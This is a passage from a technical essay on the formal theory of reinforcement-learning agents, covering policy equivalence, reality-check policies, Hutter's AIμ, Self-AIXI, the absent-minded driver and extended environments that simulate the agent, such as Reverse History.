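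| Ann continues, Bob continues, Ann continues | 3 | 5 |

Ann may have to move at two points and has two moves at each, so she has four strategies. Two of them, "stop, then stop" and "stop, then continue", end the game immediately. They differ only at Ann's second point, which she reaches only if she continued at the first, so the history leading there is impossible under both strategies. They are therefore the same plan of action, and Ann has only three plans.

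Kuhn (1953), in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, called two of a player's strategies equivalent if they lead to the same course of play whatever the other players do. He showed that two strategies are equivalent exactly when the player can reach the same points in the game under both and they give the same moves at those points. Traditional equivalence can be described in the same two ways, with the environment in Bob's role and its percepts as his moves.

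Kuhn's relation and traditional equivalence are the same in a game where the opponent can send any percept at any step. Most games allow fewer replies, and Kuhn's relation can then treat more strategies as equivalent. For example, if the lamp machine is the only opponent, two policies that differ only after a faulty switch are equivalent in Kuhn's sense but not traditionally equivalent. Kuhn also allows for players who can't see everything that has happened or who forget their own moves, whereas the agents here have the whole record.

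### Why game theorists keep the extra moves

If Ann stops immediately, she gets 2. If she continues and Bob stops, she gets 1, but if Bob continues too, she gets at least 3. So she should stop only if she expects Bob to stop. Bob gets 3 by stopping. Continuing gets him 2 if Ann then stops and 5 if she continues, so his choice depends on what he expects Ann to do at her second point. Ann's reason for stopping immediately therefore depends on a belief about a move she will never make, and the plan "stop" doesn't include that move.

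A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. One such combination is "stop, then continue" for Ann and "stop" for Bob. Ann would get 1 instead of 2 if she continued at the start, and Bob gets 0 whatever his strategy is, because Ann stops before he can move. But this equilibrium includes two bad choices at points the players don't reach. Ann would get 4 by stopping at her second point and only 3 by continuing. And if she would continue there, Bob would get 5 by continuing and only 3 by stopping.

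Subgame perfection, a condition that Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such equilibria. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which here means from every point onwards, including points that those strategies never reach. We can find the solution by working backwards. Ann should stop at her second point, so Bob should stop at his, and so Ann should stop at the start. Only "stop, then stop" for Ann and "stop" for Bob meet the condition. So a strategy can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium while an equivalent strategy is not. Everitt and colleagues apply the same condition to a single agent by requiring the best action after every history.

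The reality check of "stop, then continue" is "stop, then stop", because it repeats Ann's first move at the excluded point. That happens to be the right move here, but the check ignores payoffs. If Ann's payoff in the last row were 5 instead of 3, she would do better to continue at her second point, but the reality check would still be "stop, then stop".

### What the extra moves mean

Regarding Ann's second move as something she plans to do is odd, since her first move prevents it. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that the usual interpretation of "strategy" doesn't fit how game theorists use the term. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan of action together with the considerations that make the plan optimal. Ann's plan is to stop at the start. Her second move is one of the considerations, because it explains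 why Bob would stop, and therefore why she should.

On this reading, Ann needn't have decided what to do at her second point. Her strategy's entry for that point may just record what Bob would expect her to do. This fits Rubinstein's broader view that a good game-theoretic model describes a situation as the participants perceive it, and need not reproduce the world's physical rules.

Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, responds to a different complaint, made by the philosopher Michael Bratman and others, that the model of beliefs and desires behind game theory cannot account for the role of intentions and plans. Roy replies that the concept of a strategy already accounts for this role in ideal agents. He thinks plans have a further role for agents with limited reasoning ability, who have to construct their decision problem as well as solve it.

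The extra entries are easier to understand when the policy is a computer program. To find out what the lamp agent does after waiting in the dark, we can run the program on that record. The answer is a fact about the program and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But the game still shows why the answer could matter to someone else, as Ann's second move matters to Bob.

### Recomputing past actions or reading them

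Alexander and colleagues base their formal setting on Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The book develops a theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that tries to maximise its expected reward and assumes only that its environment follows some computable probability distribution. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) begins with a simpler agent, AIμ, which already knows the probabilities μ that govern its environment. Hutter defines AIμ in two ways, which differ in how they handle its past actions.

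In the functional form, a policy takes only percepts as input. Given x₁…xₙ, it returns the whole list of actions y₁…yₙ, where each action depends only on the percepts received before it. (Hutter has the agent move first, but the numbering here follows the earlier sections.) Hutter notes that if a policy π also depends on its own past actions, we can eliminate the dependence by recursive substitution, replacing each past action with the one π would have taken. The first action is then π(x₁), the second is π(x₁ π(x₁) x₂), and so on.

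The functional form of π therefore has no entries for impossible histories. It follows that two deterministic policies σ and τ have the same functional form exactly when they are traditionally equivalent:

- Suppose they are equivalent. For any percepts, they give the same first action, so they have the same history after the second percept. They then give the same second action, and so on.
- Suppose they have the same functional form, and let h be possible for σ. The actions in h are the ones this form gives for the percepts in h, so h is possible for τ too. Both policies then give the same next action.

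This matches the earlier count for the lamp machine. A functional form has one entry for each sequence of one or two percepts, or 4 + 16 = 20 entries, so there are as many functional forms as equivalence classes.

We can turn a functional form back into a policy on histories by having it ignore the recorded actions. For example, suppose an agent chooses S first and afterwards does the opposite of the last action in its record. Without interference, it alternates S, W, S, W. The table shows the next action after three impossible histories under the original policy, the version that recomputes past actions, and the reality check.

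| Recorded actions | Original policy | Recomputing version | Reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | S | W | S |
| S, S | W | S | S |
| W, W, S | W | W | S |

The original policy accepts the last recorded action as given. The recomputing version continues as if it had always followed its own policy, much like Wilson's agents after a foreign action. The version with the reality check has found a mismatch and frozen on S. All three policies are traditionally equivalent. Recomputing past actions and applying the reality check each select one policy from every equivalence class, but usually not the same one.

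### Hutter's equivalence theorem

In the recursive form, AIμ reads its past actions from the history and plans backwards from the last step. Let V(h) be the highest expected total reward still to come after a history h. After the last step, V(h) = 0. Before that,

V(h) = max over y of Σₓ μ(x | hy) [r(x) + V(hyx)].

Here r(x) is the reward in percept x, and μ(x | hy) is the probability of receiving x after history h and action y. The agent chooses an action y that attains the maximum. This is the same backward reasoning used to solve Ann's game, with chance replacing Bob.

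The recursive form gives an action even after histories containing actions that AIμ would not have taken, provided the percepts have positive probability given those actions. Hutter conditions on actions but assigns them no probabilities, so he avoids the undefined conditional probabilities that Everitt and colleagues encountered.

At each step, the functional form selects a whole policy with the highest expected reward among those consistent with the actions recorded so far, and uses it for a single action. Hutter then replaces the recorded actions with the outputs of the policies chosen at earlier steps, so that the final rule depends only on percepts.

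Hutter's theorem states that the functional and recursive forms take the same actions. In the 2003 article, he refers to earlier work for the proof. He had written out the proof for an agent choosing the second of three actions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where he said that the general case is completely analogous but the notation gets messy.

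The main step is to change the order in which we choose and add. In the functional form, the agent chooses its second action together with a rule that gives a third action for each percept it might receive in between. In the recursive form, it chooses the third action separately for each of those percepts. The best total is the same in both forms, because a rule may give a different action for each percept. For example, suppose there are two possible percepts. After the first, S contributes 1 to the expected reward and W contributes 3. After the second, S contributes 2 and W contributes 0. The four possible rules yield totals of 3, 1, 5 and 3. The best total, 5, is also the sum of the separate maxima, 3 and 2.

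Hutter assumes that there are finitely many percepts and actions, that rewards are nonnegative and bounded, and that the agent plans over a finite number of steps, though he notes that many of his theorems hold under weaker assumptions. Having finitely many actions guarantees that a best one exists. If several are equally good, both forms must break the tie in the same way. The agent and the environment must also be separate. Hutter models them as two machines that cannot read each other's working memory, so the environment cannot run the agent to see what it would do.

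The substitution of past actions corresponds exactly to traditional equivalence, since it works for any deterministic policy and removes only the entries for impossible histories. The theorem only resembles the result that π and π_RC behave alike in ordinary environments. It concerns a single optimal agent defined in two ways rather than arbitrary policies, and it also covers environments that behave randomly, which the result about π_RC does not.

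### Environments that one agent cannot tell apart

Hutter's two forms also describe the environment differently. The functional form gives a probability to each deterministic environment, that is, to each complete rule for responding to actions. The recursive form contains only the probabilities of percepts given actions. Hutter calculates each of these by adding the probabilities of all deterministic environments that would respond to those actions with those percepts. This sum can be the same for environments that differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

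Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, gives an example. (A POMDP is an environment whose state the agent only partly observes.) We can picture the example as two machines with two buttons each. An agent presses one button once and sees heads or tails. In the first machine, a separate fair coin decides the result for each button. In the second, one fair coin decides both, so either button would give the same result. The first machine amounts to four deterministic environments with probability 1/4 each, and the second to two with probability 1/2 each. Whichever button the agent presses, it sees heads half the time on either machine. The recursive form of AIμ would therefore treat them identically.

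Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if, for every policy, the probability of getting from any history to any other is the same in both. They are counterfactually equivalent if this also holds jointly for several agents that share the same chance outcomes. Suppose one agent presses the first button and another presses the second, and the coins land the same way for both. The probability that the first agent sees heads and the second sees tails is 1/4 on the first machine and zero on the second. So the machines are not counterfactually equivalent, although they are equivalent. Armstrong proves that counterfactually equivalent environments are always equivalent.

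He also proves that, for any finite number of steps, every such environment is counterfactually equivalent to one in which only the initial state is random. His general construction can produce far more states than necessary. For an environment like the machine with two coins, it produces 488,281,250 states, although eight are enough.

Armstrong's equivalence is traditional equivalence with the roles of policy and environment reversed, since it holds when no policy can distinguish two environments. The parallel is close for deterministic environments. Two environment functions can differ on records containing percepts that neither would return, and no agent could detect the difference, just as no ordinary environment reveals how π and π_RC differ on impossible histories.

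Counterfactual equivalence has no such close parallel. It adds something to equivalence only when the environment is random. Without coins, each button has a fixed result, so having a different agent press each button reveals nothing that separate runs would not. π and π_RC differ even though both are deterministic. Armstrong's test, in which several agents act under the same chance outcomes, would not distinguish them, because each agent would still have an accurate record of its own actions.

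## When the record or the agent is unreliable: randomness, slips and forgetting

The proof that π and π_RC behave identically in an ordinary environment assumes a deterministic policy and an accurate record. The check also assumes that the agent can compute exactly what it would have done. Working programs often violate at least one of these assumptions. Many choose some actions at random, motors slip, and programs with limited memory discard most of what they receive. The environments below are all ordinary, meaning they never run the agent, so any difference between π and π_RC comes from the agent or its record.

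### Random policies

Let π(y | h) be the probability that π takes action y after history h. As before, hᵢ is the part of a history that ends in its i-th percept. The natural extension of the earlier definition is to call x₁y₁…xₙ possible for π if π(yᵢ | hᵢ) > 0 for every i < n. For a deterministic policy, all probabilities are 0 or 1, so the two definitions agree.

The environment can be random too, provided that the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the history. The probability of a whole history h is then a product of two factors, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write out for an agent that moves first. When the environment moves first, the factors are

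- M(h) = μ(x₁) μ(x₂ | h₁y₁) … μ(xₙ | hₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁), which depends only on the environment;
- A(h) = π(y₁ | h₁) π(y₂ | h₂) … π(yₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁), which depends only on the policy.

Suppose the switch on the lamp machine works 80% of the time, and the agent toggles a dark lamp with probability 0.9 and always waits when the lamp is on. For the history (off, 0) S (on, 1) W (on, 1), M is 0.8 and A is 0.9, so the history has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

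Now suppose that σ and τ give the same action probabilities after every history possible for σ. If h is possible for σ, so is each hᵢ, and A(h) is the same for both policies. If h is impossible for σ, let i be the first index with σ(yᵢ | hᵢ) = 0. All the earlier actions have positive probability under σ, so hᵢ is possible for σ. Therefore τ(yᵢ | hᵢ) = 0 as well, and A(h) is zero for both policies. Since M(h) doesn't depend on the policy, σ and τ give every history the same probability in every ordinary environment.

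This covers the slot machine that pays out at random, which we had to exclude from the earlier induction. No number of runs would be enough to tell the two policies apart.

Alexander and colleagues formally define π_RC only for deterministic policies, so a version for random policies needs a new rule for how the frozen agent acts. The agent could draw an action from π(· | x₁) at each step or take a fixed default action. Either rule would work here, as in the deterministic case.

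### Policies that might do anything

Reinforcement-learning programs commonly explore by occasionally taking a random action. With probability 1 − τ, where τ is now a small number, the agent Kim and Lee propose takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise, it picks uniformly from all the actions. Each action therefore has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions.

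Every history is possible for such a policy, so the check never triggers and π_RC equals π on every history. The policy is therefore reflectively consistent without ever reviewing its record. The deterministic lamp policy differs from its reality check on many impossible histories, but adding exploration at any rate above zero removes all these differences.

The check then accepts extremely unlikely records. With τ = 0.02, the lamp agent waits in the dark on 1% of occasions. A record in which it waited in the dark 100 times in a row has an A(h) of 10⁻²⁰⁰ but still counts as possible. A stricter check that rejected any action with a probability below, say, 5% would eventually freeze the agent on a genuine record, because the agent itself takes such actions on one step in a hundred. π and π_RC would then no longer behave alike, even in an ordinary environment.

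### Drawing the random numbers in advance

A program may not be able to look up the probability of an action. In the software that Alexander and colleagues released, agents have a method that takes an observation and returns an action, so the check has to call that method and compare the result with the record. If the method draws a new random number each time, the check can fail on an accurate record. For the lamp agent with τ = 0.02, the recorded and redrawn actions match with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The chance that they match 100 times in a row is about 13.5%.

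Alexander and colleagues avoid this by requiring agents to be semi-deterministic. Their software creates agents from a class, a template for making copies. A class is semi-deterministic if any two copies created in the same run of a larger program act identically whenever they have had identical training. Copies in different runs may act differently. Alexander and colleagues suggest that agents could, for example, read from a fixed pool of random numbers generated in advance instead of calling a generator. If the original class is semi-deterministic, so is the class of its reality checks.

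Once the pool is fixed, the policy is deterministic for the rest of the run, and the earlier theorems apply to it. If π and π_RC read the same pool in a deterministic ordinary environment, they produce the same history. If they read separately drawn pools, they produce histories with the same distribution. Fixing the pool also lets the check detect impossible records again. For example, if the first number in the pool makes the lamp agent toggle, any record that begins with waiting is impossible for the rest of that run, although the agent might have waited in another run.

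### Calls that change the agent

Using a deterministic pseudo-random number generator isn't enough to make a class semi-deterministic. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, describe a failure they call "particularly treacherous". They study computer-game characters that learn to ignore certain players. During training, the program calls a character's policy to find what the character would have done if the player had been invisible, and penalizes the character for acting differently. They prove that with a penalty of zero, this extra call doesn't affect training if calling the policy has no side effects. But if the policy uses a pseudo-random number generator, each call advances the generator, so the next call may return a different action even without any training in between.

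A reality check that calls its own policy can fail in the same way. Suppose a policy toggles (S) if the next number from the generator is below 0.5 and waits (W) otherwise, and the generator's next four numbers are 0.31, 0.15, 0.72 and 0.40. Without a check, the agent's actions are S, S, W, S. With a check after each action, the run goes as follows.

| Call | Number used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.31 | S |
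| Check of the first action | 0.15 | S, which matches |
| Second action | 0.72 | W |
| Check of the second action | 0.40 | S, which does not match |

The agent then freezes on S. Its behavior had already changed, because the first check used up the number that would have determined the second action. So even a check that passes can change what the agent does.

Alexander and Pedersen recommend giving each policy its own random number generator and advancing that generator only when the policy is trained. The first action and its check would then both use 0.31, the second and its check would both use 0.15, and the agent would act as it does without a check. Alexander and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agents that read and write a shared file, because running one copy can change how the others behave.

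### Slips

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance that the machine carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, and the record shows the action carried out. The first slip then freezes π_RC permanently, while π continues. The chance that π_RC has not frozen after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a slip rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000.

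With a 1% slip rate, the lamp policy π keeps the lamp machine's lamp on 99% of the time in the long run, because it corrects nearly every slip at the next step. A frozen agent keeps it on only half the time. If the agent has frozen on S, the lamp flashes, and if it has frozen on W, the lamp changes only when the agent slips, about once every 100 steps.

Because agents slip, it therefore matters in practice what a policy does at points it would never choose to reach. Subgame perfection requires a strategy to play well at those points too. The reality check does not do well at such points, although the lamp policy it belongs to does.

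If the record shows the intended action instead, the equivalence still holds. We can treat the slip as part of the environment, which receives the chosen action but sometimes responds, at random, as if it had received a different one. The probabilities of its responses still depend only on the recorded history, so the result for random environments applies. However, the agent may not know what its body did. A designer can avoid this by recording the intended action as the action and reporting the executed one in the next observation. The check ignores percepts, so the report of a slip cannot trigger it, but π can still use the information.

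An agent could also count slips as part of its policy. If a slip can turn any action into any other, the combined policy gives every action a positive probability, so the check never triggers. The agent then tolerates its slips but can no longer detect a forged record.

### An agent that cannot reconstruct its history

An agent with limited memory may have no record to check. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver planning his trip home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

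A policy that takes the whole history as input could continue at the first exit, leave at the second and collect 4. The driver cannot follow it, because both exits give him the same input. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by continuing with some probability p, drawn afresh at each exit. His expected payoff is then

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

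Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish absentmindedness from ordinary forgetting. A decision problem has perfect recall if the decision maker can always remember what he has faced and done. It has absentmindedness if he cannot tell some point from an earlier point on the same path. They prove that random choice can do better than the best deterministic strategy only when there is absentmindedness, and that whenever there is, random choice does better for some payoffs.

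A deterministic agent that has forgotten its actions but remembers its percepts can recompute each action from its policy, as Hutter's functional form does. The resulting record is complete, but it passes the check automatically, so the agent would not notice that it had once slipped. The absent-minded driver can't recompute his actions this way, because he doesn't know how many percepts he has received. From his policy he can work out only a probability for where he is. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on arriving at an exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first.

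Drawing random numbers in advance doesn't help him either. If he draws one number in the bar and uses it at both exits, he does the same thing at both and gets at most 1. If he reads a new number from a prepared list at each exit, he has to keep his place in the list, and he can work out from his place which exit he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such memory aids. A check that examines each action as it arrives needs much less memory than a full record. It only has to store whether it has failed and, if so, which action to repeat.

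The example is also famous for what Piccione and Rubinstein call a paradox. If the driver takes 0.6 as given and chooses p again at the exit, the best value is 1/3, although he has learned nothing he did not expect and his preferences are unchanged. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations when planning and when acting differ but are not inconsistent. A calculation supports them. Suppose the driver treats his behavior at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3 and chooses only what to do at this one. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because after the first exit he can expect (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. The apparent inconsistency comes from letting him change both choices at once while keeping a belief that depends on the old ones. Piccione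 and Rubinstein also show that an optimal strategy is consistent over time if we treat the decision maker at different times as separate selves.

### Agents that learn what they would do

Even with a perfect record, an agent still has to evaluate its own policy exactly, and it may have only a learned model of itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, called Self-AIXI. It resembles AIXI, but it is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It starts with a class of candidate policies and a prior weight for each. After each action it takes, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weighted average of the candidates, written ζ, is its prediction of its own behavior. It then takes the action that would be best if it followed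 ζ from the next step onwards.

Suppose one candidate toggles a dark lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and the two start with equal weight. After the agent has toggled a dark lamp once, the first candidate has 64% of the weight. After the agent has toggled a dark lamp ten times and never waited, the first candidate has 99.7%.

The reality check treats a mismatch as evidence that the history is unreal, whereas Self-AIXI treats it as evidence about which policy it is following. A candidate policy's weight falls to zero, and stays there, exactly when the candidate gives a recorded action probability zero and so makes the history impossible. In effect, Self-AIXI applies the check to each candidate, but a failure eliminates that candidate instead of freezing the agent.

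Catt and colleagues prove that if the true policy is among the candidates, the expected error in predicting the future under ζ tends to zero on histories that the policy itself generates. The result does not cover histories that the policy could not generate, and convergence alone would not make a learned self-model safe to use for a reality check. Suppose the model judges each action once, with independent errors, and a single error freezes the agent. If the chance of error is 1/n for the n-th action, starting from the second, the chance of no freeze in N actions is 1/N, which is 1% after 100 actions and tends to zero. If the chance of error is 1/n², the chance of no freeze is (N + 1)/(2N), which never falls below one half. The chance of error tends to zero in both cases, but only in the second does the agent have a reasonable chance of never freezing.

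Self-AIXI doesn't need to pass such a test. Catt and colleagues show that its expected reward approaches that of AIXI if its own policy is in the class of candidates and it is "sensible off-policy". The second condition means that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value after the worst available action is less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action it takes, where γ is the rate at which it discounts future rewards. For γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times. So although the self-model learns only from genuine histories, the proof relies on an assumption about histories that depart from them by one action the agent didn't choose. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this assumption holds except in some exotic cases. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

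The first assumption is difficult because the agent's policy depends on the class of candidates that has to contain it. An agent that can predict its next action could do the opposite. The reality check avoids this because it covers only actions after shorter histories. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers can be consistent because they may be random. If an agent toggles when it expects to wait and waits when it expects to toggle, the prediction "toggle with probability 1/2" can still be correct. Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. A computer can approximate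 the construction arbitrarily closely, but how close it has come at any given time is unknown.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the agent therefore has a self-model but doesn't consider itself part of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, which instead uses a single distribution to predict the whole history, including its own actions. They consider a simple environment that returns the agent's latest action as the next percept. For some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero. The distribution leaves some probability unassigned because some programs never produce an output. If we rescale it so that the probabilities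 sum to 1, it eventually predicts the percepts of any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Both results are for worst-case actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the harmful sequences itself.

Kim and Lee remove the "sensible off-policy" assumption for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes explores at random. They still require its policy to be among the candidates, and show that, given suitable settings, its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin ε of the optimum. They also cite a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can achieve this in general environments for a margin below 1/4. Exploration plausibly helps because the agent's genuine histories then include departures from its preferred action, and the self-model can learn from them. Because exploration gives every action positive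 probability, a reality check on this agent would never trigger.

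## Where the equivalence fails: environments that run the agent

Even in an ordinary environment, π and π_RC can behave differently if a motor slips or a random number is drawn at the wrong time. An extended environment can treat them differently even when the record is accurate and the policy is deterministic, because it can run the agent on invented histories and use the actions it outputs.

### The formal definition

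Alexander and colleagues define an extended environment as a function μ with two inputs, an agent π and a history. The agent and the environment interact according to these equations:

- x₁ = μ(π, ⟨⟩) and y₁ = π(x₁);
- xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = π(x₁y₁…xₙ₊₁).

An ordinary environment is the special case in which μ does not depend on its first input. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the broader term "policy-dependent" for environments that vary with the agent's policy.

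If the agent and environment are both deterministic, the second input is redundant, because μ could reconstruct the history up to step n from π and n. Alexander and colleagues keep the history as an input because it fits the intuition better and makes the similarity to ordinary environments clear. They also point out that some programs plan by simulating their environment, and that an extended environment reverses these roles by simulating the agent.

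The proof that π and π_RC have identical interactions fails here at lines 1 and 4, because μ(π, h) and μ(π_RC, h) can differ for the same history h.

### A reward for one impossible history

Alexander and colleagues prove that this matters using an environment that runs the agent only once. Let o be an observation, let a and b be different actions, and let t be the history (o, 0) b (o, 0). Before the agent's first action, the environment runs the agent on t. If the agent outputs a, the first percept is (o, 1). Otherwise it is (o, 0). Every later percept is (o, 0).

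The policy π₁ outputs action a after every history. π₂ outputs action b after t and action a after every other history. Neither policy starts with b, so t is impossible under both, and the two are traditionally equivalent.

| | π₁ | π₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on t | a | b |
| First percept | (o, 1) | (o, 0) |
| Actions taken | a, a, a, … | a, a, a, … |
| Total reward | 1 | 0 |

The two agents always act identically, but only one receives a reward. The reward arrives before that agent's first action, and no later action can change the total.

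Because t is impossible, the reality check of π₂ repeats its first action, a, after t. It also gives a after every other history, so it equals π₁. The check therefore raises the total reward from 0 to 1.

If we reverse the rule, so that the first reward is 1 when the answer on t is anything other than a, then π₂ gets 1 and its reality check gets 0. In the October 2021 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues mention environments that punish an agent whose simulated copies appear to freeze, and call them "highly contrived". But the original rule is nearly as contrived as the reversed one. The gain under the original rule also isn't evidence of self-reflection, because π₁ ignores its input.

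### Exactly which environments can tell the difference

The paper does not state which extended environments can separate traditionally equivalent policies, but we can work it out from the earlier results. (The argument here is not from the paper.)

Suppose that before each percept the environment may run the agent as often as it likes. It chooses each test history based on the genuine history and the answers so far, and the percept depends on nothing else. Suppose also that every test history is possible for the agent. Then two traditionally equivalent policies, σ and τ, have identical interactions with the environment:

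- The environment begins with the same test history for both, because it has no information yet that could distinguish them. This history is possible for σ, so σ and τ give the same answer.
- The next test history depends only on that answer, so it is also the same for both, and so is the next answer. This continues until the last test.
- After identical answers, the environment returns the same percept.
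- The genuine history is possible for both policies, so they take the same action. The argument then repeats for the next percept.

An environment can make sure that its test histories are possible by letting the agent fill in the actions. It runs the agent on a first percept, records the action, adds another percept and runs the agent again. It can explore any number of invented futures this way, which is all the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs. The environment can also test whether a given history is possible by running the agent on longer and longer beginnings of it and stopping at the first mismatch, so it runs the agent only on possible histories.

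Without the restriction to possible histories, any two different policies earn different total rewards in some environment. If σ(h) ≠ τ(h) for some history h, let the environment run the agent on h, give a first reward of 1 if the answer is σ(h) and 0 otherwise, and give no reward afterwards. Then σ earns a total of 1 and τ earns 0.

Being able to run the agent doesn't by itself help an environment distinguish policies. Environments that run the agent only on possible histories distinguish exactly the same pairs of policies as ordinary environments do, so any further ability to distinguish policies comes from running the agent on impossible histories.

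An environment that runs the agent on an impossible history may still treat traditionally equivalent policies alike, since it may ignore the agent's answer. The reality check provides a test: an environment treats all equivalent policies alike exactly when replacing any policy π with its reality check π_RC never changes the percepts. If the environment treats equivalent policies alike, this replacement cannot change the percepts, because π and π_RC are equivalent. Conversely, if the replacement never changes the percepts, then any equivalent policies σ and τ receive the same percepts as σ_RC and τ_RC, respectively. Equivalent policies have the same reality check, so σ and τ receive the same percepts.

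### Reverse History

For many agents, Alexander and colleagues' Reverse History environment uses impossible histories at almost every turn. It always shows the same observation, and the first reward is 0. After each action yₙ, it runs the agent on the record in reverse order, xₙyₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁…y₁x₁. The next reward is 1 if the agent outputs yₙ on this reversed record and −1 otherwise. The agent earns rewards by acting as it would if everything so far had happened backwards. They suspect that people might be unable to do this, since a person trained to speak backwards would still hear the speech as sounds in forward time.

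The agent from earlier chooses S first and afterwards does the opposite of the last action in its record. Its genuine actions are S, W, S, W and so on, with or without the reality check.

| Step | Genuine action | Earlier actions, reversed | Answer and reward under π | Answer and reward under π_RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | none | S, 1 | S, 1 |
| 2 | W | S | W, 1 | W, 1 |
| 3 | S | W, S | W, −1 | S, 1 |
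| 4 | W | S, W, S | W, 1 | W, 1 |
| 5 | S | W, S, W, S | W, −1 | S, 1 |

At every odd step from the third on, the reversed record begins with W, which this agent never chooses first. Under π, the simulated agent does the opposite of the final S. Under π_RC, it gets stuck on S, which happens to match the real agent's action. The total reward under π never exceeds 2, while π_RC earns 1 at every step.

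The check can do just as much damage in the same environment. Suppose another agent chooses S at the first step and W at every later step, whatever its record contains. Reversing a record doesn't change its length, so without the check the simulated agent always chooses the same action as the genuine agent, and the reward is always 1. With the check, the simulated agent always chooses S from the third step onwards, because the reversed record then opens with W and fails the check. The genuine agent chooses W, so it receives −1 at each of those steps. Neither this agent nor the previous one learns from its rewards, so neither example tests the conjecture that the check tends to help intelligent agents.

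Whether a test history is possible can depend on the policy as well as the environment. Alexander and colleagues describe another environment, which rewards an agent for acting as if only its last few steps had happened. The lamp policy looks only at the latest percept, so any shortened version of its genuine record is still possible. But the alternating agent's record becomes impossible if we shorten it so that it opens with W.

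Reverse History also takes a lot of computation to run. To test a practical agent on a history, the environment has to train a copy of the agent on it. If each test history extends the one before, the environment can train a single copy alongside the real agent, as in the environment Ignore Rewards. But Reverse History puts the newest percept and action at the beginning, and the order of training may affect what the agent does, so the environment has to create a new copy at each step and train it on the whole reversed history.

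Step n therefore takes n − 1 training updates, and N steps take N(N − 1)/2. The test runs in the 2021 version last 100,000 steps, which would take about five billion updates, compared with about 100,000 for a single growing copy. Alexander and colleagues converted 23 of their original 25 environments to the single-copy method. The exceptions were Reverse History and an environment based on déjà vu, which inserts new material into the middle of the test history. They kept both in their library, marked as slow, and used other environments in their place for the benchmark.

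Impossible histories are not expensive in themselves. The environment that tests π₁ and π₂ needs only one run on a history of two percepts.

### Environments that inspect the program

An extended environment is defined to take a policy as input, and a policy is a function, so it has no running time. Programs that compute the same policy can have different running times. For example, on a possible history of 20 percepts, one of the two programs for π_RC described earlier runs π 524,288 times and the other runs it 20 times. An environment that rewarded a program only if it ran π fewer than 1,000 times would treat the two differently, although they give the same action after every history.

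The software that accompanied the 2021 version includes environments of this kind. One uses a debugger to count the steps an agent's program takes to choose an action, and rewards quick responses. Another calls the program redundantly to see whether it returns the same action, and rewards determinism.

A third environment runs a copy of the agent with half the learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly new data changes what a program has learned. It gives a reward of 1 if the copy would have taken the same action as the agent, and −1 otherwise. Suppose two programs compute the same policy with a learning rate of 0.2. One reads the rate from the setting, while the other has 0.2 written into its code and ignores the setting. Halving the setting makes the first program's copy learn more slowly but has no effect on the second's. The second program therefore always gets 1, while the first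 gets −1 whenever its copy would act differently.

The 2021 version notes that this environment requires more than the formal definition provides. The 2022 paper presents it alongside the other extended environments, but describes it in terms of computer programs for the agent and is deliberately vague about how to change the rate.

| What the environment can use | Agents that some such environment can separate |
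|---|---|
| The genuine history | Policies that are not traditionally equivalent |
| Also the agent's answers on possible histories | The same |
| The agent's answers on any history | Policies that differ on at least one history |
| The agent's program | Also different programs for the same policy |

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure is

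Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

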